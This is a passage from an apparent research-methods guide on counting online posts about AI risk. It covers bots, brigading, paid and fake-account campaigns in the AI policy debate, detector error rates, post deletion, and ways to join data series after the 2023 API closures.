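Automated accounts mostly add to the number of posts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report on a network of AI-run political accounts on X, found that the accounts took part only by replying in real users' threads. Few people liked or reposted the replies, although each got some views because it appeared in those threads. A similar network posting about AI risk would raise the post count and lower the average number of likes per post.

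Bot comments can also draw replies from real users. Logé and Ghori (2025), in *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender*, posted AI-written comments under YouTube videos from an account whose profile said it was an AI. Some got no response, and others started arguments with people. Deleting the AI's comments from the data would leave the human replies they prompted. YouTube's moderation removed many of the first comments, so platform filtering can also lower the comment count.

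Real users who post AI-written text differ from bots because they may well mean what they post. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post about extinction belongs in the count. If chatbots lead people to post more often, counting distinct accounts is more reliable than counting posts.

Brigading, in which a group from elsewhere arrives together to post, vote or report in a community, can raise or lower its comment count. Suppose a subreddit about AI normally gets 200 comments a day. If 300 outsiders each leave one, the count rises to 500. If they report the regulars instead and an automatic filter removes half the comments, it falls to 100. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) found that less than 1% of Reddit communities started 74% of conflicts between communities, and that users in the targeted communities became less active. A brigade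 could therefore produce a short peak in comments and then a dip.

A researcher can look for brigading by plotting newcomers separately from accounts that had commented in the community before the peak. A rise in newcomers doesn't prove brigading, because many people who turn up after a resignation like Jacob Coxon's have simply seen the news.

Ways to buy reach include advertising and paid verification. X's paying subscribers can get a checkmark and higher placement for their replies. The company first sold the checkmark to ordinary users in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so a change since then in whose replies get likes may have nothing to do with AI. The checkmark also doesn't show that an account belongs to a real person, and the EU fined X in 2025 partly for the checkmark's misleading design.

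### How common bots and AI-written text are

The familiar estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts are bots is from 2017, so it isn't current, and it doesn't measure the share of posts that come from bots. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025), a review of 49 publications, includes this estimate. It also covers a study in which bots made up 6% of a sample of accounts that had shared articles from unreliable sources in 2016 and 2017, but sent 31% of the tweets linking to such articles.

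The fraction also depends heavily on the subject, so figures from other topics can't reliably be applied to AI risk. Another study in Rodič's review classed 71% of users discussing certain low-value stocks as bots. In Germany, bot activity rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election period.

*Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a June 2026 newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, cites a more recent figure from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Programs made 57.4% of the requests to a selection of those sites. Those requests include loading a page without posting anything, so the figure doesn't measure the share of posts made by bots.

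In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a detector for AI-written text on Reddit posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it labelled as AI-written rose from 1.3% to 2.5%, while on Medium, a blogging site, the share rose from 1.8% to 37%. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of the 1.3% were probably human posts that the detector mislabelled. Under the formula given earlier to correct for false positives, the true Reddit figure for October 2024 would be about 1.2% if the detector caught every AI-written post, and 2.3% if it caught half. The share of AI-written posts on Reddit could be much higher two years later.

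Readers can't be relied on to notice AI-written comments. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where people ask others to argue against their opinions, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had posted more than 1,700 such comments there over about four months without asking for consent. Some comments included invented life stories, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. About 14 comments a day would hardly change a large subreddit's comment count, so a normal count doesn't show that all the commenters are human.

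### Why bot detection has become weaker

A bot detector is usually trained on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. It finds the features that best separate the two groups, such as how often an account posts, how old it is, who it follows and how repetitive its text is. It then gives each new account a score, and the researcher chooses a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people by mistake.

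Rodič shows that this research has concentrated on Twitter, and many of the labelled accounts date from the years of free access. Bots of that period often repeated themselves or wrote clumsily. A language model can now write fluent, varied text for every account, so those clues are disappearing. The other clues have become expensive to collect. At X's price of half a cent per post, reading the last 200 posts from each of 10,000 accounts costs $10,000. Botometer, a widely used detector from Indiana University, stopped receiving new Twitter data in 2023.

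Investigators therefore rely more on signs that don't depend on writing quality. *PromptPasta*, a report by the security company Alethea on a network that used generative AI, points to accounts created in batches, reused profile images, identical replies and a lack of original posts. These are signs of coordination, but people can also coordinate without bots, as when supporters of a petition all paste the same text.

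### What happens when a detector removes accounts

Suppose 1,000 accounts post about AI risk and 100 of them are bots. A detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people will remove 80 bots and 90 people. Counting every account as a person would have overstated the true number of people, 900, by 11%. After the removal the count is 830, which is 8% too low, and more than half of the removed accounts belonged to people.

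The same detector does worse when bots are rare and better when they are common.

| Bots among 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Fraction of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% |

A researcher can estimate how many bots there are without knowing which accounts they are. In the first example, the detector flags 17% of accounts, and the false-positive formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true fraction of bots. But the 80% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate have to be measured on accounts like the ones in the study, so error rates measured on Twitter bots from 2017 aren't suitable.

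Removal works better for counts of posts, since bots tend to post more. If each bot writes ten posts and each person two, the 1,000 accounts produce 2,800 posts, 56% more than the 1,800 that people wrote. Removing the flagged accounts leaves 1,820 posts, 1% too many. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the 200 remaining bot posts nearly cancel out the 180 human posts lost.

The people flagged by mistake are also unlikely to be typical. New accounts that post about a single subject look like bots, including those of people who joined the platform because an AI researcher's resignation alarmed them. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of established users and 30% of newcomers, filtering out the flagged accounts will remove part of the surge the study is meant to measure.

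### Who pays for posts and views

Groups that warn about AI risk and groups backed by the AI industry both pay for attention. Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), describes the first kind, including the British non-profit ControlAI. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Tracking only ControlAI's channel would have captured about 0.2% of these combined views.

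Many of the 1.8 million SciShow views probably came from people who watch the show whatever its subject, so they aren't a count of people looking for a warning about AI. Hank Green, who made the sponsored post, may not be worried himself, since he said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes an eight-week fellowship for about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including job losses. If the fellows return to their usual subjects afterwards, a time series of their posts about AI will rise when the fellowship starts and fall when it ends.

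On the industry side, Build American AI is an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) quotes a WIRED investigation reporting that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message that Chinese AI is a threat. The group also bought adverts to recruit supporters, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It now claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, having spent roughly a dollar on advertising for each.

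| Who paid | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned | Content on AI safety, with 30 projects funded by April 2026 |
| ControlAI | Not published | Two YouTube videos with 3.4 million views between them |
| Build American AI | $5,000 per video offered | TikTok videos on Chinese AI |
| Build American AI | $500,000–600,000 by early March 2026 | Adverts with 10–12 million views |

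Ordinary users can earn money this way too. In *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 per post for videos about the cost of living. One of those videos got nearly 3 million views. Bensinger and Thompson also mention a similar campaign that paid people to call for tighter regulation of AI.

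Counts of AI risk posts will include some of this content by mistake. A video that calls Chinese AI a "danger" to Americans would match many queries that combine an AI term with a risk term, even though it isn't about loss of control or extinction. The precision of those queries would therefore fall during a paid campaign.

AI groups can also pay for views of adverts that have nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns before the US midterm elections in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advert praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Researchers should therefore check what an advert is about before subtracting its views. They can do this for YouTube adverts using Google's public archive of political adverts.

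### Manipulation found in the AI debate

The largest known network of fake accounts in this debate has more than 400 members on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The Midas Project, an industry watchdog, reports in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* that the accounts have posted thousands of times since November 2025, mainly against limits on selling AI chips to China. They have also attacked Anthropic for its views on safety and dismissed calls to slow AI down. They generally side with Nvidia, which says it has tried and failed to identify the source of the accounts.

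The count includes dismissive posts, so this network raises it even though its accounts argue that there is little to worry about. The effect is probably tiny. If the accounts wrote 5,000 posts in a year and a fifth of them concerned AI risk, they would add about three posts a day to the count across three platforms.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 real influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles, in at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Most disclosed no payment. The investigation identified the posts by a tracking address that their shortened links all passed through, so it would miss any paid post without a link. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Earlier, in January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspiciously similar posts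 by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill on chip exports.

Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, describes reporting that connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. One mocked "doomers", while the other, "John Doomer", posed as one and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. Even a careful human labeller would mark that post as a sincere warning. According to the Tech Oversight Project, almost everyone who amplified the accounts' content was affiliated with Leading the Future, so it may have added little to the totals.

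Other cases are less closely related to AI risk. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centers for Americans' electricity bills. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a largely AI-written site that published nearly 100 articles and used invented reporters' names to question AI safety advocates. The super PAC, Leading the Future, said that a contractor had used the site without the PAC's knowledge. Such articles would distort a count of news stories more than a count of posts.

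#### The reaction to Coxon's resignation

The two sides of the AI debate accused each other of manipulation after Coxon resigned. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the attacks on AI safety advocates into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Every type spiked right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to investors, lobbying groups and others linked to the AI industry, though some had no known ties to it.

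Johnston looked for accounts pushing these attacks, so the data can't show what share of the backlash they produced. A sudden spike doesn't prove coordination either, since thousands of people were reacting to the same thread. A random sample of all the posts attacking AI safety that month would give a better estimate of how many came from industry-linked accounts. Johnston runs the Midas Project and is critical of the industry, but concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI risk.

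The opposing claim is that safety groups bought the attention Coxon received. Obsolete answers that no fake campaign could get over 100 million views on X in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. Cost alone doesn't rule out a paid campaign, since Build American AI's adverts cost about five cents per view. At that price, 100 million views would cost $5 million, a fifth of what one donor gave Leading the Future. But there seems to be no published evidence that anyone bought views for the thread. Polling, which fake X accounts can't answer, also moved in the same direction. Johnston cites figures from Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public grew more in a week than in the past year.

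Most of these investigations come from critics of the AI industry, which may be one reason most of the manipulation they found favours the industry.

### Measures that are harder to distort

Suppose that in one month 700 people write one AI risk post each and 100 people write three each. The next month both groups grow by half, so real discussion grows 1.5-fold, and 50 fake accounts add 60 posts each.

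| Measure | First month | Second month | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5-fold |
| Distinct accounts | 800 | 1,250 | 1.6-fold |
| Posts, counting at most three per account | 1,000 | 1,650 | 1.65-fold |
| Share of posts by the most active 1% of accounts | 2.4% | About 17% | Not a measure of growth |

The number of distinct accounts and the limited count both come close to the true figure without identifying the fake accounts. The share of posts written by the most active 1% of accounts doesn't correct the count, but a jump like this one is a reason to check who those accounts are. The change in this share matters more than its level, because a few people write most posts on any platform.

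The limit on posts per account has to apply separately to each week or month, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results. A single limit for the whole period, like the one Brooks and Dupuis used, removes the older posts of the most prolific accounts.

These measures all require the usernames of the accounts that posted, which X's count service doesn't return. Comparing the results with and without suspected accounts can be cheaper. With a list of their usernames, a researcher can count those accounts' matching posts separately and subtract them from the total. At about 35 names per query, 400 accounts need 12 queries. Daily counts for a year need 12 requests per query, so the total is 144 requests, or $1.44. The researcher should do this before X suspends the accounts, since their posts may then disappear from one or both counts. If discussion grows 1.5-fold with the suspected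 accounts and 1.4-fold without them, wrongly suspecting some of them has little effect on the result.

Most of these checks fail to detect cheap paid posts. If real discussion stays at the first month's level and a sponsor spends $12,000 to pay 400 people $30 each for one post, the number of distinct accounts rises by 50%. The limit of three posts removes none of the paid posts, and the share written by the most active 1% barely changes. A researcher could look for repeated phrases, shared links and sponsorship labels, but a paid post in someone's own words may have none of them.

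View counts need a separate check because one sponsored video or viral thread can get more views than all the other posts that month combined. Reporting total views with and without the ten most viewed posts, along with the median views per post, shows whether a rise is widespread. Posts labeled as sponsored can have a separate line on the chart.

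## Joining a series when its data source changes

When a researcher loses one data source and switches to another, the count can jump even if people post as before. For AI risk, the worst break came in 2023, when X and Reddit ended free access just as public discussion was growing rapidly. On X, a researcher can now rerun many broken series from the beginning for a few dollars. Elsewhere, researchers usually either splice the two series, by rescaling one to match the other, or show them as separate lines.

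### What the 2023 closures broke

Twitter announced the end of free access nine weeks after ChatGPT came out and seven weeks before the pause letter. A researcher who lost access in February and switched to another source in early March would have ChatGPT's release in the old data and the pause letter in the new data. If the number of posts tripled between the two events, the letter might explain the whole rise, or the new source might return more posts.

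Teams also lost access to Twitter data on different dates. Crossref, which tracks online mentions of research papers, lost it on 22 February, according to its *Dropping Twitter as an event source* (2023). Other academics kept access until about the end of May. Two charts of the same subject can therefore have breaks three months apart, one before the pause letter and one after it.

Crossref also had to delete the tweets it had already collected, and Rodič reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete their datasets. Without the old posts, researchers can't apply new search terms or a better classifier to the earlier years, and have only the totals already calculated.

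A series can also break when a platform removes a field from its post data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) relied on a field showing which application had sent each tweet, and Twitter removed that field during data collection. If an AI risk series had used the field to filter out automated posts, its count would have jumped when the filter stopped working.

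In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about their work on X. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms (Dang, 2023, *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*). Another 47 were continuing, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting new data. The coalition sent the survey through mailing lists, and people whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so these numbers don't show what fraction of all projects ended. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Reddit was the most popular destination for researchers who planned to switch. Anyone who moved a series there faces a second break in March 2027.

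In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies published between 2006 and 2024 that used Twitter data. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13%, leaving it about 30% lower than if it had grown by another 25%. Much of the 2024 research probably used data from before the closure, so the full effect may be larger.

Counts of everyday words can help separate the effect of an event from that of a new source. If AI risk posts triple when the source changes, while posts containing "breakfast" and similar words rise by half, the new source probably returns about 1.5 times as many posts of every kind, which leaves a twofold rise that may be due to the event. The method requires counts of the everyday words from both sources, and it fails if the new source covers some subjects better than others.

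### Why old posts are undercounted later

Searching an archive finds fewer posts than live collection would have, because users delete posts or make their accounts private, and platforms suspend accounts. In *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly tweets become unavailable. Once an hour for a day, they collected all the tweets they could find from a single second, about 4,500 each time, and then repeated the searches daily for ten days. To measure longer periods, they looked up random samples of tweet IDs from archives covering five years.

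| Age of the tweets | Still available |
|---|---|
| One day | 93.9% |
| Ten days | 89.2% |
| One month | 84.4% |
| One year | About 67%, from their formula |
| Three and a half years | About 51%, from their formula |
| Eight to eleven years | About 48%, from a separate comparison |

For tweets at least a month old, their formula is:

share still available = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017 × age in days)

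As on Reddit, these losses can create a false rise. If people wrote 1,000 AI risk posts every week, a search in early December 2026 would find about 505 from the last week of May 2023 and 805 from the second week of September 2026. A chart of these counts would show discussion growing by about 60% between the extinction statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Dividing each week's result by the share still available only roughly corrects for this. The formula dates from before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Pfeffer and colleagues warn that it can't account for events such as a mass exodus of users.

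Posts on heated subjects may also disappear faster than others. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, rechecked TikTok videos they had collected in the weeks around Germany's 2025 election. By early March, 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the rest.

Measuring the loss on AI risk posts themselves is better than using the general formula. If a researcher still has the IDs of 10,000 AI risk tweets from April 2023, looking them up again costs at most about $50 at X's current price per post. If 4,000 of them (40%) are still available and a search finds 3,000 AI risk posts from that month, the estimated original total is 7,500. The general formula would give about 6,000.

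X's count service may not need this correction. X's *Frequently asked questions*, written for enterprise customers, describes its counts as "pre-compliance", meaning that they aren't adjusted for deleted posts. The newer full-archive counts also skip the compliance filtering that search applies, so they may work the same way. If so, dividing a count from May 2023 by 0.51 would nearly double a correct figure. Because X doesn't say whether its counts ever drop old posts, a researcher should test this by repeating a count over several months.

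Reposts disappear along with the original tweet, so if X suspends one widely shared account, a series that includes reposts can lose thousands of posts from a single week.

Reactions change in the opposite direction, because likes and views accumulate after a post appears. A program that collects posts within seconds will record almost no likes, while a search a year later will return close to the final total. Switching from the first method to the second therefore makes engagement appear to rise sharply. Follower counts also date from the day of collection, so in data collected now, someone who had 500 followers in 2023 and has 200,000 today will look like a prominent voice in the 2023 debate.

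### How close the substitutes come

Even two official sources can return different numbers of tweets for the same search. Pfeffer and colleagues ran the same searches at the same time through Twitter's free academic service and its paid Premium service. The paid service returned 774,485 tweets, 3% fewer than the free one. A team that switched from the free service to the paid one would have recorded a small drop, although both searched the same archive.

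#### Official research APIs

TikTok's and Meta's research APIs have much larger gaps. Bekavac and Mayer used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended around two elections, then looked for the same posts through the APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

A series can show change accurately if it always misses the same fraction of posts. But Meta has changed which accounts researchers can study by twice lowering the minimum number of followers. Bekavac and Mayer applied the original minimum and both lower ones to the same Instagram posts.

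| Minimum followers | In force | Share of the recorded posts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 50.65% |
| 1,000 | From 11 November 2024 | 88.55% |
| 100 | From 10 November 2025 | 97.53% |

A researcher counting these posts as they appeared would have seen a 75% jump in November 2024 and a further 10% rise a year later, with no change in what people posted. The first jump came six days after the US presidential election, so the researcher could easily have mistaken it for a political effect. The jump was probably larger for all public posts, since recommended posts tend to come from bigger accounts. If Meta also applies the new limit to old posts, rerunning the whole series removes the jump.

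TikTok's research API can also return different results for the same search. A researcher interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues searched twice for one politician's videos from a single month. The first search returned 10 videos and the second returned 9, while the politician's profile showed 12. For a small count, running each search several times would at least show how much the results vary.

The API can fail altogether. Zhou and colleagues' study of language models and health covers news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit from December 2022 to December 2024, but its TikTok data stop on 18 August 2024 because of an internal API error. The team reported the error to TikTok, which hadn't fixed it when they revised the paper.

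TikTok supplied 3,272 of the 21,773 relevant items in Zhou and colleagues' study. If each source had produced items at a steady rate, a combined monthly count would have fallen by about a sixth when the TikTok data ended. They avoided this problem in their chart of emotional tone by giving each source its own line and stating why TikTok's ended early.

#### Commercial tools, scraping and donated data

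Commercial monitoring tools such as Brandwatch are sometimes the only way to get data from both sides of the 2023 break. A company that paid for access throughout may have an unbroken record, which would be more useful than a cheaper source that starts in 2024. Mimizuka and colleagues' interviewees complained that they often couldn't get the data they needed from these suppliers, and that the suppliers collected data less systematically than the old APIs did. Before buying, a researcher should ask for the supplier's counts of a few everyday words over time. A sudden change in all of them would suggest that the supplier's source changed.

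Scraping works better for starting a new series than for repairing an old one. The interviewees described gaps in historical data and scrapers that stop working when a platform changes its site or blocks them. One said he "really wouldn't trust" long-term research that relied on scraping. Legal risk also makes it hard to promise that a series will continue. In the 2023 survey, 104 of the 167 researchers worried about legal action over their data or findings. Boutopoulou describes UK proposals for clearer guidance on public-interest scraping, followed by legal protection for it.

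Researchers can also ask users to donate copies of their own account data. Donation mostly yields past data, which is an advantage for a broken series, although Boutopoulou treats it as a weakness. A single file from someone who has posted since 2021 can cover the periods before and after the 2023 break.

Measuring a rare subject through data donation takes many donors. If 1,000 donors each write 20 posts a month and 0.5% of those posts are about AI risk, the monthly total is 100, which can vary by about 20% either way by chance alone. The sample would also leave out many people who left after the takeover, because those who deleted their accounts in 2022 can't donate their posts now.

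#### Search-engine results

Search-engine results differ most from the original data of the substitutes tested here. In *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma*, Poudel and Weninger (2024) searched Google for Reddit posts and tweets containing each of 1,000 words. They compared the results with a nearly complete copy of Reddit for January 2023 and with 14.6 million tweets about Covid-19 from spring 2020.

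| | Full data | Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Average Reddit score | 49 | 551 |
| Median Reddit score | 1 | 21 |
| Average followers of the person tweeting | 63,250 | 544,935 |
| Median followers of the person tweeting | 873 | 21,547 |

Google's results favoured popular posts, were less political and less negative than the full data, and omitted whole subjects. Posts saying that AI companies will get everyone killed are both political and negative, so Google would probably underrepresent them more than announcements of new AI products.

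Collecting more results wouldn't fix this, because a post's position in the results had almost no relation to its popularity, so typical, little-noticed posts were not concentrated further down the list. Most searches also stopped at 100 results. Poudel and Weninger searched one day at a time to avoid this limit, but a busy day could still reach it.

Search services are attractive because they cost less than the platforms' own APIs. At 2024 rates, a million results cost $59 through a search service, $240 through Reddit's API and $5,000 through X's. Search results can help researchers find examples or new search terms, but they aren't suitable for counting posts.

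### How splicing works

Splicing requires a period that both sources cover. If the old source gives 400 posts a week and the new one 250 in the same weeks, the splicing factor is:

factor = old count ÷ new count = 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6

Multiplying later readings by 1.6 puts them on the old scale, so a reading of 300 becomes 480.

This assumes that the ratio stays the same after the old source ends. If the true ratio has since fallen to 1.2, because the new source now covers more of the platform, the right figure is 360. The spliced figure of 480 is a third too high, and the error can't be detected from the new data.

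The ratio between the two sources is uncertain even during the overlap. If the old source has 400 posts in one week and the new source has 250 of those same posts, the ratio estimated from that week could be between about 1.5 and 1.7 by chance alone. Using more weeks narrows that range but doesn't protect against later changes in the ratio.

#### When the difference isn't a ratio

Multiplication can be wrong from the start. For example, both sources might find the same 250 AI risk posts each week, while the old one also returns 150 irrelevant posts about the alignment of car wheels and spines. The ratio is again 1.6. If a resignation raises the new count to 1,000, the old source would have returned 1,150, but multiplying by 1.6 gives 1,600, which is 39% too high.

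An overlap that includes both quiet and busy weeks can show whether the two sources are related by a constant ratio or a constant difference. If the new source gives 100 in a quiet week, the old source would give 160 under a constant ratio of 1.6 and 250 under a constant difference of 150. Four ordinary weeks with counts that barely change from week to week can't distinguish the two rules, even if the ratio is exactly 1.6 in each.

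#### Creating an overlap afterwards

Most series that broke in 2023 have no overlap between the old and new sources, because the old source stopped before the researcher found a new one. If the new source has a full archive, the researcher can create an overlap later. For example, someone with weekly counts from early 2023 can search X today for the same weeks and compare the two sets of counts.

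But the comparison mixes coverage with deletion. If a program recorded 400 matching tweets a week in April 2023, and a search today finds 200 a week for the same period, the factor appears to be 2. According to Pfeffer and colleagues' formula, though, about half of all tweets that old have disappeared. That explains the entire difference, so the new source finds every matching tweet that is left.

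Multiplying a recent count by 2 would therefore overstate the number of posts. If a search finds 300 posts from last month, about 84% of the originals are still available, so the original number was about 357. Doubling gives 600, which is 68% too high. The researcher has to correct both counts for deletion before calculating the factor.

If the new source covers the whole period, it is usually better to use it alone. Full-archive counts make this possible on X. The old counts are still useful as a check, because if the two sources show rises of very different sizes in spring 2023, at least one of them has a problem.

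### When to show two lines

Joining two series is reasonable when both sources measure the same thing on the same platform and overlap for at least a couple of months, and the ratio between their readings stays steady through quiet and busy weeks. The chart should mark the join and show a range for everything after it. With a conversion factor between 1.2 and 1.6, the reading of 300 becomes 360 to 480. If a claimed rise disappears at the lower end of the range, the data don't support it.

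Without a usable overlap, showing two lines with a gap between them is better than splicing them based on a guess. Readers can still see that discussion doubled during the old series and rose by 40% during the new one. They can't tell whether there was more of it in 2026 than in 2022, but they couldn't learn that from a guessed splice either.

Two lines are also the right choice when the sources measure different things. Posts on X and Bluesky come from different people, and the within-and-between calculation handles movement between the two platforms better than a splicing factor could. YouTube views before and after August 2026 are defined differently, and the size of the difference probably depends on how often a channel's videos autoplay, so a factor calculated for one channel may be badly wrong for another.

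Errors compound when a series is joined more than once. A Reddit series might use Pushshift data until 2023, a volunteer archive until 2027 and Reddit's research programme after that. If each of the two joins makes the later figures 20% too high, the newest ones are 44% too high.

### What to record

Pfeffer and colleagues recommend publishing the dates of collection, the exact query, and the API and endpoint, which is the particular service within the API. A series meant to last for years needs a fuller record:

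- The query text, with its language and repost settings and any list of accounts or communities.
- The source, including the supplier's name and the version of the product.
- The date and time of each collection, as well as the dates the posts come from.
- A dated copy of the terms in force, especially the rules on keeping and deleting data.
- Every failed request and missing day, so that nobody later reads a gap as silence.
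- The classifier's version and instructions, and the results of each hand-labelled check.

The data provider's terms determine what a researcher can still do after access ends. Crossref had to delete its stored tweets within days of losing access, which left no time to calculate new totals. A researcher who saves daily counts of AI risk posts and of several everyday words from the start will still have those counts, if the terms allow keeping them.

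Recounting the same past week every month, for example 3–9 April 2023, also helps to detect a change in the source. On X this costs one cent each time. A slow decline, such as 5,000 posts, then 4,980, then 4,965, probably comes from deletions. A sudden fall to 4,100 means that the source has changed, because the number of posts written in a past week is fixed. The monthly recounts show when the change happened, and the counts just before and after it give a first estimate of the splicing factor.
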